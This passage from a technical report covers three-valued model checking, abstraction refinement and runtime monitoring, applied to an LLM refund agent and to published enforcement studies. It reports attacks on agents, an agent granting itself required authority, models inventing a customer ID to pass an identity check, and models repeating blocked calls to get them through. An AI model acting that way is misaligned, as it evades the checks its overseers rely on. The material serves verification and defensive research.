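
Suppose the shop has good reason to believe that its model's choices at $m$ fall within these ranges:

| Choice | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| ask for details | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| send for review | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| pay at once | 0 | 0.003 |
| close | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Asking leads back to $m$, so the probability that a case ends in an unapproved payment is $p_{pay} / (1 - p_{ask})$. Its smallest value is 0, and its largest is 0.003/0.7, or about 0.43 per cent, when both probabilities are at their upper ends. The smallest probability that a case ends in any payment, approved or not, is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent, when the probability of closing a case is as high as possible.

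| Requirement for a single case | Range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An unapproved payment has probability at most 1% | 0 to 0.43% | true |
| An unapproved payment has probability at most 0.1% | 0 to 0.43% | unknown |
| A payment of any kind has probability at most 50% | 62.5% to 88.9% | false |

P1 itself is still unknown, because the upper end is above 0.

Bengt Jonsson and Kim Larsen proposed interval probabilities for specifying systems in 1991, three years after Larsen and Thomsen's modal transition systems. In 2006 Harald Fecher, Martin Leucker and Verena Wolf used them for abstraction, with a three-valued version of a probabilistic temporal logic. In 2017 Shiraj Arora and M. V. Panduranga Rao studied incomplete models in which the probabilities are known but some labels are not. Existing probabilistic checkers can check these models, much as two ordinary checks can handle a partial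 Kripke structure.

Unknown labels can make the range very wide. If the refund agent closes every case and $d$ (the message contains personal data) is unknown at $c$, the probability of sending personal data could be anywhere from 0 to 1, no matter how precisely the shop has measured the model's choices.

### A thousand clean runs

The ranges have to come from somewhere, and for a large language model they usually come from testing. Suppose the shop runs its agent on 1,000 independent cases and sees no unapproved payment. If the true rate per case is $p$, a clean result like this has probability $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5 per cent when

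$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

So the shop can state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 0.3 per cent. This means that if the rate were higher, fewer than one such test in twenty would come out clean.

A rate of 0.3 per cent sounds low, but the shop handles many cases. Over a batch of 200 independent cases, the probability of at least one unapproved payment could be as high as

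$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{200} \approx 0.45.$$

The range of risk for the whole batch runs from 0 to 45 per cent, so if the shop tolerates a risk of 1 per cent, the verdict is unknown. The shop would need about 60,000 clean runs to make the verdict true.

Reaching a verdict of "false" takes far less testing than reaching "true". If just one of the 1,000 runs had ended in an unapproved payment, the same method would give a lower limit of about 1.02 per cent for the batch. That is barely enough for "false" at 95 per cent confidence, and a stricter two-sided interval would leave the verdict unknown. A few more bad runs would make it "false" under either interval.

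A "true" from such a calculation is weaker than a "true" from a model checker, because it rests on a sample and can be wrong even when everybody has done their work correctly. Several things make it weaker still:

- *Several ranges at once.* If each of the four ranges at $m$ holds with 95 per cent confidence, all four together may hold with only 80 per cent.
- *Several attempts.* If the shop tests twenty models whose true rate is just above 0.3 per cent, the chance that at least one comes out clean is about 64 per cent. Choosing that model and reporting only its test would be misleading.
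- *Dependent cases.* If the 200 cases in a batch influence one another, the upper limit rises from 45 to about 60 per cent.

The most important assumption is that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. An update to the model breaks this assumption, and a new product range or a holiday season may break it too. Customers can also break it on purpose. A customer who finds a message that makes the model pay at once can send it 200 times, and the model may pay at once in close to 100 per cent of those cases, whatever happened in the 1,000 test runs. The guard that removes "pay" would stop all of these payments.

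## How does refinement remove unknown verdicts, and when does it fail?

The rule that large approved refunds go to a second reviewer was unknown until the engineer drew separate states for large and small refunds. *Three-valued abstraction refinement* automates this kind of repair. It starts from a small graph in which each state stands for many real situations, and repeats three steps:

1. Check the property, and stop if the verdict is true or false.
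2. If the verdict is unknown, find a label or a step that makes it unknown.
3. Split a state to remove this cause, and rebuild the affected part of the graph.

In step 3, the program has to work out which real situations belong on each side of the split. It can usually do this for orchestration code, but doing it for a language model is much harder.

### Refinement from counterexamples

The most widely used refinement method has only two verdicts, true and false. Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg and colleagues introduced it in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), where they tried it on a large Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells).

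Grumberg's *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking* gives the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property is $AG\,AF\,\mathit{red}$, "the light keeps turning red". If we merge green and yellow into one state, *go*, the step from green to yellow becomes a step from *go* to itself. The checker then reports a counterexample in which the light stays in *go* forever. No real run does this, so the counterexample is *spurious*.

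To check whether a counterexample is spurious, the program computes the set of real states that a run could occupy at each step. For the path red, *go*, *go*, *go*, these sets are {red}, {green}, {yellow} and the empty set. A real run cannot follow the path past yellow, because yellow has no step back into *go*. The merged state seemed to allow the loop because green does have such a step. Splitting *go* into green and yellow removes the counterexample.

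This method works for properties about all paths, but not for recovery properties such as $AG\,EF\,c$, "from every state the agent reaches, it can still close the case". A merged graph may contain a path to closing the case that no single run can follow, so a "true" verdict is unreliable. If the property is false, no single path is enough to show the violation, because the violation is a state from which every path fails to close the case.

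### A game that can end in a tie

*A Game-Based Framework for CTL Counterexamples and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement* (Shoham and Grumberg, 2003) handles all of CTL by treating the check as a game between a prover and a refuter. Each position pairs a state with a part of the formula. The refuter moves at "and" and at "every next state", where one failure refutes the claim. The prover moves at "or" and at "some next state". If a play never ends, the refuter wins when an "until" or "eventually" remains unfulfilled, and the prover wins when the formula is an "always".

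Both players can take may steps, but a player can win only if all of that player's own steps through the graph were must steps. Otherwise, that player can at best tie. The property is true if the prover can force a win, false if the refuter can, and unknown if neither can.

For P3 (payment can be reached), the prover has to get from $r$ to $p$. The step $r \to m$ is a must step, but every step out of $m$ is only a may step, so the prover cannot win. The refuter cannot win either, because the prover can still move to $p$ and tie.

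Their algorithm labels each position true, false or unknown. When it labels a position unknown because of another unknown position, it records which one. Following these records leads to the place where the uncertainty entered. There are three possible causes:

| Cause of the unknown | How to split the state |
|---|---|
| A fact is unknown there | Separate the situations where it is true from those where it is false |
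| A may step leads to a position that would settle the formula | Separate the situations that really have this step from those that do not |
| A may step leads to another unknown position on a loop | Separate them in the same way |

The verdict on the second-reviewer rule is unknown because the fact "over €100" is unknown at $h$. The program can split $h$ on this fact by reading the code. The verdict on P3 is unknown because of a may step out of $m$. To split $m$, the program would have to separate the conversations after which the model reviews or pays from all other conversations.

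Sometimes one side of a split is empty. If every situation has the step, the position gets a definite value, and if none has it, the program deletes the step. Positions already true or false keep their values, so each new round refines only the unknown part. Shoham and Grumberg prove that the loop always ends with a definite verdict when the real system is finite. It may run forever when the system is infinite.

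### A split that loses a verdict

Splitting a state can also lose a verdict the checker has already proved. Suppose the shop's code puts approved refunds in a queue, $q$, and pays them in daily runs. Refunds of up to €100 are ready for the next run, and larger ones wait through one run first. The graph has a must step h → q and two may steps out of the queue, q → p for refunds that are ready and q → q for those that must wait.

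At $h$, the checker can prove $EX\,q$, "an approved refund can enter the queue", but $EF\,p$, "an approved refund can be paid", is unknown because q → p is only a may step. The program therefore splits $q$ into $w$ (waiting) and $y$ (ready), which produces two must steps, w → y and y → p.

The must step out of $h$ is now gone. Since $h$ covers both large refunds, which go to $w$, and small ones, which go to $y$, neither step exists in every situation $h$ covers. The checker can no longer prove $EX\,q$, and it still can't prove $EF\,p$.

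Patrice Godefroid, Michael Huth and Radha Jagadeesan suggested in 2001 that the program keep the old state alongside the new ones. This preserves the old verdict, but Shoham and Grumberg point out that the new information is then little use. The must step from $h$ leads to the old $q$, while the must steps to a payment start from $w$ and $y$.

A must step can instead lead to a set of states, which records that the language model always picks some option. Here $h \to \{w, y\}$ is a must step because every approved refund enters $w$ or $y$. From $w$ the refund moves to $y$ and then to $p$, and from $y$ it moves directly to $p$, so $EF\,p$ is true.

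| Graph | $EX\,q$ at $h$ | $EF\,p$ at $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| One queue state | true | unknown |
| Queue split into $w$ and $y$ | unknown | unknown |
| Split, with the old $q$ kept | true | unknown |
| Split, with a must step h → {w, y} | true | true |

The program can build these sets without a search. At the start, it gives each state a must step to the set of all its may successors. After a split, it replaces each split state in an old set with its parts, leaving out any part that the source cannot reach. This preserves every definite verdict, and the extra steps require almost no additional computation. In *3-Valued Abstraction*, Shoham and Grumberg (2006) later showed that even these graphs do not always give as many definite verdicts as a given choice of merged states allows.

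### Splitting inputs instead of states

Onderka and Ratschan avoid may and must steps. They attribute the shortage of three-valued refinement tools to the complexity of the older notations, and propose splitting a system's inputs instead of its states.

Their example is a controller for an aircraft's landing gear, with three bits of memory. When the leftmost bit is 0 the gear is extended, and when it is 1 the gear is retracted. At each step the controller reads the position of the pilot's lever. These are the steps that matter:

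| State | Next state |
|---|---|
| 000 (start) | 001 or 011, depending on the lever |
| 001 | 010 |
| 010 | 010 or 110, depending on the lever |
| 011 | 111 |
| 111 | 101 |
| 101 | 101 |

Suppose the aircraft loses power in flight while the gear is retracted. The controller restarts at 000 with the lever set to "retract", passes through 011 and 111, and stays at 101. The pilot then cannot extend the gear unless someone restarts the controller. This never happens in normal operation, so testing could easily miss it.

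Let $b$ mean "the leftmost bit is 1". The controller should satisfy the recovery property $AG\,EF\,\neg b$. A checker can find the bug by proving the negation, $EF\,AG\,b$, which says that the controller can reach a state from which the gear stays retracted forever.

#### The state-based method

The coarsest graph has one state, XXX, where X marks an unknown bit, and a must step from that state to itself. Splitting XXX into 0XX and 1XX leaves 0XX with no must step, since 001 leads only to 010 and 011 leads only to 111. A checker that uses only may and must steps between single states then can't prove that 0XX has a next state. Adding a must step from 0XX to the set {0XX, 1XX} restores that verdict, but proving $EF\,AG\,b$ takes two more rounds of splitting.

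#### The input-based method

The input-based method runs the controller from its start state with the lever unknown. From 000, the controller can go to 001 or 011, which the method combines into 0X1. The next states are X1X and then XXX, which leads back to itself. The leftmost bit is unknown in both X1X and XXX, so the verdict is unknown.

The program now splits only the first reading of the lever. The start state gets two steps, one to 001 and one to 011. From 011 the controller goes to 111 and then to 101 whatever the lever's position, so $EF\,AG\,b$ is true after one refinement.

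Both steps out of 000 are ordinary steps that certainly exist, because the lever can be in either position. Where the program has not split an input, the uncertainty is in the bits of the next state, not in whether the step exists. The result is a partial Kripke structure, and two ordinary checks are enough to get the verdict.

The branch that begins at 001 is not needed for this proof, but in a larger system it could contain millions of states. Onderka and Ratschan therefore let the program replace 001 with XXX, which has the same role as the all-unknown state $s_?$. This leaves five states: 000, XXX, 011, 111 and 101. The choice of which state to replace matters, because replacing 011 instead would hide the bug until a later refinement.

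#### Soundness, monotonicity and completeness

Let $f(s, i)$ be the state that the real system enters from state $s$ on input $i$. An abstract state $\hat s$ covers a set of real states $\gamma(\hat s)$, and an abstract input $\hat\imath$ covers a set of real inputs $\zeta(\hat\imath)$. The program uses a list of abstract inputs $\hat q(\hat s)$ at each abstract state. For the lever, this list is {X} before the split and {0, 1} after it. The abstract step function $\hat f$ gives the next abstract state.

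Four conditions guarantee soundness, meaning that every definite verdict holds for the real system:

- The abstract start state covers exactly the real start state.
- If a label is true or false at $\hat s$, it has that value at every real state in $\gamma(\hat s)$.
- At every $\hat s$, each real input is in $\zeta(\hat\imath)$ for some $\hat\imath$ in $\hat q(\hat s)$.
- If $s \in \gamma(\hat s)$ and $i \in \zeta(\hat\imath)$, then $f(s,i) \in \gamma(\hat f(\hat s, \hat\imath))$.

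Refinement is monotone if it never loses a definite verdict. This requires each new abstract input to lie within an old one, each old one to contain a new one, and each new result of $\hat f$ to lie within the old result. Every step in either graph then has a match in the other, as with the completeness preorder. An abstract state that covers fewer real states must also have labels and steps at least as precise as those of one that covers more.

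The refinement loop is complete if it always ends with the correct verdict. This requires finitely many abstract states and inputs, and every refinement must add information. If no coarser abstraction settles the property, the program must also be able to continue refining until it has single inputs and exact steps, so it must be able to compute $f$.

#### A test and a real bug

Onderka and Ratschan built a tool called machine-check and tested it on artificial systems with a recovery property. Without abstraction, the running time grew exponentially in every case. Splitting inputs stopped the growth from irrelevant inputs, and replacing unneeded results with X also stopped the growth from irrelevant calculations. When the property depended on the growing part, refinement mostly added overhead. They did not compare machine-check with older three-valued tools, because the choice of abstraction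 would dominate the results.

They also found a bug in a real program, which tunes an oscillator by choosing an 8-bit output value. The program sets one bit at a time to 1, starting with the most significant, measures the frequency, and resets the bit to 0 if the frequency is too high. After the last bit, it corrects the value in memory but never writes the correction to the output, so the last output bit is always 1 after calibration.

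Onderka and Ratschan expected the program to always be able to return to its starting point with an output of zero. In less than 20 seconds, machine-check showed that it could not always do so. The program had been running in a physical device, with 8-bit hardware giving only 7-bit precision, and they doubt anyone would have noticed the bug without formal verification. They then added irrelevant inputs that gave the program more than $2^{80}$ reachable states. machine-check still found the bug in under a minute, with a final graph of 17,333 states.

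The original program has only 61 instruction words, so this shows that the method can ignore a huge amount of irrelevant data, but not that it can handle a large program in which most of the data matter.

### How verdicts change without a third value

In a monotone three-valued method, a definite verdict never changes. Piribauer and Zschuppe study what happens to CTL properties when a program refines ordinary two-valued graphs. They write $\Box\Phi$ for "$\Phi$ is true in every refinement" and $\Diamond\Phi$ for "$\Phi$ is true in some refinement". Each graph counts as a refinement of itself. They ask which laws about $\Box$ and $\Diamond$ hold for every CTL formula.

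Some formulas act as *buttons*, which refinement can always make true and which then stay true. Others act as *switches*, which refinement can always turn on and off again. Piribauer and Zschuppe construct a system with switches that has infinitely many groups of paths. A switch is on while some group has exactly one path that the graph keeps separate from the rest. The program can turn it off by separating more paths in that group, and on again by starting on a new group.

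Piribauer and Zschuppe prove that, with enough independent buttons and switches, the only laws valid for all finite abstractions of this system are those of S4.2, a standard modal logic. These laws already follow from basic properties of refinement, such as that a refinement of a refinement is a refinement and that any two abstractions of the same system have a common refinement. CTL adds no further laws, so in general the verdict on the next graph cannot be predicted from a "true" on the current one. Piribauer and Zschuppe call their results "to some degree negative".

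Two laws may still be useful in practice:

$$\Diamond\Box\Phi \wedge \Diamond\Box\Psi \Rightarrow \Diamond\Box(\Phi \wedge \Psi), \qquad \Box\Diamond\Phi \Rightarrow \Diamond\Box\Phi.$$

A program can prove that a system has two properties by finding, for each property, a refinement that settles it permanently. If the real system itself counts as one of the refinements, a property is true of the system when every refinement can be refined further to make the property true.

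The negative result is about the worst case. A finite system has no permanent switches, because refinement ends at the system itself. Some infinite systems may obey more laws than S4.2.

### Refinement with a language model inside

None of these papers covers a system with a language model, so this report's account of how far their methods carry over is analysis, not published results. There are two ways to apply the input-based method to the refund agent.

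One way is to treat the model's reply as an input, like the lever. The orchestration code then serves as $f$, and the program can split the reply by value. Suppose the code makes payments of up to €500 and sends larger ones for review. If the graph treats all "pay" replies alike, the rule "no payment exceeds €500" is unknown. After the program splits the replies into amounts up to €500 and amounts above it, only the smaller ones lead to $p$, so the rule is true for every model.

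For P1 (no payment without prior approval), the same approach splits the reply at $m$ into its four values, which gives four ordinary steps and makes P1 false. A pilot can move the lever either way, but the shop's model might never output *pay*, so this "false" is only a warning about the code. To get a verdict about the model the shop uses, the engineer has to draw the four steps as may steps, which makes P1 unknown again.

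The other way is to make the model part of $f$ and treat customers' messages as the inputs. The program must then separate the messages that lead the model to pay at once from those that don't. The fourth soundness condition requires the abstract step for a set of messages to cover the model's reply to every message in the set. A program can compute such a cover for ordinary code by analysing the instructions, and a neural network verifier can do it for a small network. But a large language model can only be queried, and each query gives the reply to just one message. The only safe cover for untried messages is therefore "any of the four actions".

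The context window is finite, so there are finitely many cases and the completeness theorem applies in principle. But the program might have to query the model on every possible context, and there are far too many to try. If the model samples its replies at random, the random numbers count as inputs too.

Grumberg describes a method for two components that raises the same difficulty. The checker first examines each component separately, treating the other as unknown. If neither check gives a definite verdict, it combines only the unknown parts of the two games. In Grumberg's small example, the combined game has four positions. For the refund agent, the first step works on the code and narrows P1 to one open question, whether the model ever takes m → p, but the second step needs a graph of the language model.

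### One bad run and a thousand clean ones

Refinement can add must steps to a graph or remove may steps from it. Observing a language model normally supports only adding must steps.

Suppose the shop's log contains one unapproved payment. A must step requires every situation in its source state to have the step, so the engineer can't make m → p a must step, because m stands for every conversation and the log covers only one. But the engineer can split off two states, r₁ for that exact request and m₁ for that exact conversation. Each stands for a single situation whose step is in the log, so r₁ → m₁ and m₁ → p are must steps, and the refuter can win by following them. Under Shoham and Grumberg's definition, a property is false if it is false at any initial state. P1 is therefore false for this deployment, meaning this version of the model with these settings and this code.

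Suppose the log contains a thousand conversations and no unapproved payment. The engineer can split them all off in the same way, each with a harmless must step. All other conversations remain in $m$, which keeps its may step to $p$, so P1 is still unknown. P1 would still be unknown after a million clean runs. Those runs would support an upper limit on the probability of an unapproved payment, which is a different claim from P1.

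The asymmetry is reversed for P3 if P3 means that at least one request can lead to a payment. The engineer can express this by adding a single start state, before any request arrives, with a must step to the logged request. One paid refund then makes P3 true, while any number of unpaid cases leaves it unknown. If P3 has to hold for every request, one paid refund settles it only for the logged request, because a property is true only if it is true at every initial state. A log of the model's behaviour cannot settle P2 (every case is eventually closed) either way, because a case that is still open may close later, and a later case may never close.

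The asymmetry comes from untested conversations. If the model's replies are repeatable and the shop queries every prompt that can arise, as Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb did for small games, $m$ has no untested cases left, and the engineer can remove the may steps that never occurred.

When the shop installs a new model, the old log no longer describes the deployment, so P1 goes back to unknown, whether the log had shown it to be false or had contained only clean runs.

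### Learning about the agent or changing it

An engineer might delete the step m → p from the graph for two reasons. In a refinement, the agent stays the same, but the engineer has learned that its model never pays at once. With a guard, the agent changes, because its code no longer carries out that payment. The resulting graph is the same in both cases, and P1 is true on it.

If the engineer deletes the step after a thousand clean runs, neither reason applies, because nobody has shown that the model never pays at once and the code would still carry out the payment. The checker returns "true", but the graph no longer covers everything the agent can do, so the verdict is unsound. To prevent this, the engineer can record the reason for each deleted step. If the reason is a fact about the model, the engineer has to establish it again after every model update. A guard remains in force until someone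 changes the code.

Refinement preserves definite verdicts. If the log contains an unapproved payment, P1 is false, and learning more about the same deployment cannot make it true. To make P1 true, the shop has to change the agent, for example by adding the guard.

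## What can a running agent do while a verdict is unknown?

The shop might release its refund agent while P1 (no payment without prior approval) is still unknown. The shop's code then has to decide, many times a day, whether to carry out the action the model has just picked. At that point the code has the record of the current case, which was not available to any check before release.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

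*Runtime verification* checks a property against a run while the run is going on. The program that does this, a *monitor*, has only the beginning of the run to work with. In 2011 Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart set out a three-valued version for LTL. With $u$ for the run so far and $\beta$ for an infinite continuation, the verdict on a property $P$ is

- true if $u\beta \models P$ for every $\beta$,
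- false if $u\beta \models P$ for no $\beta$,
- unknown otherwise.

Suppose the model asks a customer one question, then sends the case for review, and the shop pays. The run is r, m, m, h, p, c. For a single run, P1 becomes $\neg(\neg h\ U\ p)$ and P2 (every case is eventually closed) becomes $F\,c$. The monitor can treat any sequence of states as a possible continuation, or only those that the agent's graph allows.

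| Run so far | P1 | P2, any continuation | P2, continuations in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| r, m | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| r, m, m | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| r, m, m, h | true | unknown | true |
| r, m, m, h, p | true | unknown | true |
| r, m, m, h, p, c | true | true | true |

P1 becomes true at $h$, because any later payment in this case has an approval before it. P2 also becomes true at $h$ if the monitor has the graph, since fixed code leads from there to $c$. If the model had paid at once, P1 would have become false at $p$, too late to stop the payment. The code therefore has to check each action before carrying it out.

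A monitor's "unknown" is about how one run will continue, whereas the model checker's "unknown" is about which system the shop has. Suppose the shop learns that its model sends some cases for review and pays others at once. The shop then knows that P1 is false for the agent, but the monitor still returns "unknown" when the next request arrives, because that case may go to review. Without that knowledge, a "true" from the monitor at $h$ settles P1 for one customer but leaves it unknown for the agent.

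### Properties that never get a verdict

If the monitor allows any continuation, P2 can become true during a case but never false, because the agent might still close the case. The shop can also monitor its whole log, which has no end. "Every payment has an approval" can then become false but never true, because a later case may contain a payment without one. "Every request is eventually closed", $G(r \Rightarrow F\,c)$, can never become true or false, because an open case may still close and a later one may never close.

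A property is *monitorable* if every finite run has some finite extension that makes the verdict definite. $G(r \Rightarrow F\,c)$ is not monitorable, and running the monitor for longer will never produce a definite verdict. The approval rule is monitorable, because an unapproved payment at any point would make its verdict false, but the verdict stays unknown forever if the agent never makes such a payment.

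One remedy is to set a deadline, such as the limit of three questions, which turns the promise into a safety property. Another is to wait for the run to end. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks rules about tool calls before each call where possible, and defers "eventually" rules until the agent has finished. No continuation is left at that point, so every rule is either satisfied or violated. Waiting works for a single task but not for the shop's log, which never ends.

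### Presumably satisfied, presumably violated

P6 (no closing message contains personal data) is hard to check at run time for a different reason. The code can now read the message, but nobody has an exact test for personal data. A filter that looks for typical words is only approximate.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, give such guesses their own verdicts. Their monitors return "satisfied" or "violated" when the evidence is exact, and "presumably satisfied" or "presumably violated" when it comes from a heuristic. To combine several monitors, they take the worst verdict in the order

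$$\text{satisfied} < \text{presumably satisfied} < \text{presumably violated} < \text{violated}.$$

If the refund agent's approval monitor returns "satisfied" and its word filter returns "presumably violated", the combined verdict is "presumably violated". The shop can choose in advance whether to block the message in that case or send it to an employee.

Bauer and colleagues had used the same four values to express doubt about the future of a run. Kekatos and colleagues avoid that doubt by allowing only rules about the past and the present. They point out that a rule such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility" would reintroduce doubt about the future, and that each verdict would then need two separate scales.

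The main example is an agent that plans medical evacuations. It requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and amends the cargo list so that the free text mentions ammunition. Each call is acceptable alone, but together they put ammunition on a protected aircraft in hostile airspace. Detecting this requires information about location, earlier events and the text. The system tries each call on a copy of its world model and carries it out only if the combined verdict permits it.

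Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks of this sort and nine harmless runs:

| Monitors in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 |
| Any one of the three | 7 |
| Best pair | 3 |
| All three, with presumed violations sent to a person | 1 |
| All three, with presumed violations blocked | 0 |

No monitor combination refused a harmless run. None of the nine attacks succeeded, but with so few attacks the true success rate could still be almost 30 per cent, so the team also generated 400 variations, and none of those succeeded either. However, the variations came from the same families of attack, which the team had designed against its own rules. The text monitor uses a fixed list of words, so an attacker can evade it by paraphrasing.

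In a larger simulation, a scripted planner that did not know the rules broke them in 77 per cent of 400 missions without the monitors and in none with them. Blocking reduced deliveries from 100 to 85 per cent. In all 60 missions that the planner abandoned, it could not reach any permitted facility, so it could have delivered only by breaking a rule. A test with a real language model, Llama 3.2 3B, had only twelve runs per condition. Under attack, the model reached a forbidden state in six runs without the monitors and in none with them. The monitors also refused an average of 4.6 calls per run when nobody was attacking.

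The team then attacked its own enforcement and found two gaps. Three tools could place a patient's record without passing the location check, and the agent could issue itself the authority that a rule required. The team closed the second gap by recording who issued each authority. The refund agent needs the same safeguard, because P1 provides little protection if the model can write the approval.

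### Acting when the missing fact makes no difference

An unknown fact matters only if it could change what the agent should do. Suppose the shop sends all damaged goods to a reviewer, and undamaged goods only if the refund is over €100. If the refund is €250, the goods go to the reviewer either way, but if it is €40, the decision depends on whether they are damaged.

Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, build a gate on this idea, which they call *completion-aware authorization*. Let $s$ be a record with some fields unresolved, $C(s)$ the set of all ways to fill those fields, and $\pi$ a fixed policy that assigns an action to every complete record. The gate computes

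$$\mathit{Act}(s) = \{\pi(c) : c \in C(s)\}.$$

If this set has one member, the gate authorizes that action; otherwise it abstains. As long as the true record is in $C(s)$, an authorized action is the one the policy would have chosen with full information. If two completions call for different actions, no fixed rule can choose correctly for both.

The gate applies the idea behind thorough semantics to actions instead of formulas. With $D$ for "damaged" and $L$ for "over €100", a case goes to review if $D \vee (\neg D \wedge L)$. When $D$ is unknown and $L$ is true, evaluating the formula step by step gives "unknown", but every completion ($D$ true or $D$ false) gives "review". Trying all completions is practical for a handful of fields with short lists of values, but the number of completions multiplies with each unresolved field.

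#### Disagreement between models

In the main experiment, three language models each filled in five fields from the same security advisory, and the policy used those fields to determine how urgently to install a patch. In one case, two models marked attacks as "confirmed" and the third marked them as "unknown". A majority vote records "confirmed", and the gate selects an immediate patch. If the system instead records a conflict, three different actions remain possible, so the gate abstains, which is the correct answer in this benchmark.

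Shan and colleagues replayed 36 cases with several ways of merging the models' answers. The gate should have abstained in 12 of the cases and acted in the other 24.

| How the system merges disagreeing answers | Wrongly acted (of 12) | Acted when it should (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Records a conflict | 0 | 17 |
| Takes the majority | 1 | 20 |
| Keeps the last answer to arrive | 2 to 4 | 19 to 22 |
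| Prefers one definite value over "unknown" | 6 | 21 |

They also prove that a merging rule that always leaves more completions open can never authorize an action that a stricter rule would not. This is because if every completion in a set leads to the same action, so does every completion in a smaller set inside it. Of the rules in the table, recording conflicts leaves the most completions open, so it never authorizes an action that the others would not.

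The numbers are weak evidence. The advantage over a majority vote depends on a single case, and the correct answers came from the same policy that the gate applies. The gate also cannot help when all three models make the same mistake. The paper's abstract reports that executing the policy in code, instead of asking a language model to apply it, raised accuracy from 24.2 to 100 per cent. But the model that scored 24.2 per cent had not received the policy, and it also scored 100 per cent when it did.

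### Blocking only what is already lost

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, allows a tool call if at least one continuation of the run could still satisfy all the rules. It therefore blocks on "false" and proceeds on "unknown". Requiring "true" before every step would not work for rules about order. P1, for example, is unknown from the moment a request arrives, so the refund agent could never start.

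Agent-C translates the rules and the record of calls into first-order logic and gives them to Z3, a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true. If Z3 finds none or reaches its two-minute limit, Agent-C discards the call. It does not discard a call just because later calls could still determine whether the rules are met.

For "before" rules, this prevents every violation. If a rule requires the agent to identify the customer before it reads an order, reading the order first would make the rule false immediately, so Agent-C stops the call. For "after" rules, Agent-C can only detect violations. If every opened file must later be closed, Agent-C lets the agent open a file, because the agent may still close it. If the file is still open at the end of the run, Agent-C marks the run as an error, but it can't make the agent close the file.

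The evaluation used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written rules. These are the percentages of tasks that the agents completed without breaking a rule:

| Model | Retail, no enforcement | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, no enforcement | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5 | 53.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 73.6 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
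| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5 | 80.5 | 42.0 | 43.5 |

No run broke a rule with Agent-C, but the algorithm guarantees this if the formal rules match the written ones, so the completion rates are more informative. They rose most for the weaker models, probably because those models broke the rules most often without enforcement. In a further set of retail tasks, simulated customers tried to get something the rules forbid. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 per cent of these attempts succeeded without enforcement and none succeeded with it. Enforcement made ordinary tasks take 44 per cent longer with Qwen3-32B.

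How Agent-C retries after a rejected call also affects how many tasks are completed. If it has access to the model's token probabilities, it goes back to the start of the rejected call and samples another one. With commercial models, it has to send the whole prompt again. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1 per cent of retail tasks with the first method and 36.5 per cent with the second.

### What blocking can cost

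*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on the same benchmark for two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. A verifier examined each proposed action and sent rejected ones back for revision. It intercepted up to 94 per cent of the actions that broke a rule, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. When at least one action was rejected, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21 per cent of runs on the simpler tasks and close to zero per cent on complex retail tasks. The agents also used between 2 and 2.8 times as many tokens. In many of the unsafe completions, the model invented a customer's ID to get past the identity check.

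Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential single-study finding in their survey, but rate its certainty "Very Low", the bottom of a four-level scale, which means that further studies will probably find substantially different numbers. The result comes from one benchmark, and nobody has replicated it. They give the same rating to the claim that runtime enforcement achieves full compliance, which rests on Agent-C and one other system.

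The details of the experiment give further reasons for caution:

- The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions.
- After three rejected attempts in one turn, the system carried out the last proposal anyway, so that the run could continue. The experiment therefore did not test strict blocking.
- The abstract gives the 94 per cent as a share of rule-breaking actions, and the introduction as a share of runs.
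- A completion rate below 5 per cent is not the same as a loss caused by blocking. In the Agent-C study, Qwen3-8B completed only 11 to 12 per cent of tasks safely with no enforcement at all.

The contrast with Agent-C suggests that the effect of blocking on task completion depends heavily on how the blocking works. Agent-C's rules compare the customer who passed the identity check with the owner of the order in the shop's database, so they catch an invented ID that a language model judging actions from the conversation can miss. The Agent-C study also tested DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether an agent follows a policy. DynaGuard cut Qwen3-32B's safe completions in the retail tasks from 25.5 to 9.6 per cent but made almost no difference in the airline tasks.

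The agent also needs a way to continue. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on step-by-step procedures. When the system blocked a wrong call with a warning, five of the seven followed the procedures better. When it ended the run after repeated violations, four of the seven did worse than in any other setting, because they had no chance to recover. However, the warnings don't guarantee compliance, because a model can get a blocked call through by repeating it exactly. Dantas and colleagues suggest that refusals put a model in situations that were rare in its training, where it makes more mistakes, but no study has tested this.

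### Block, ask, fall back or find out

The code has other options besides blocking a doubtful action, and they suit different unknowns.

| Response | When it suits | Example in the refund agent | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, and let the model choose again | The action would make a rule false | The model picks "pay" before an approval | The model repeats the action or looks for a way around the rule |
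| Ask a person | The evidence calls for judgement | The word filter flags a closing message | Too many cases for the staff |
| Fall back to a fixed action | Nobody can answer in time | The code sends a standard closing message | The fixed action breaks another rule |
| Gather a fact | One missing fact would decide the action | The code looks up whether the goods are damaged | No available source can settle it |

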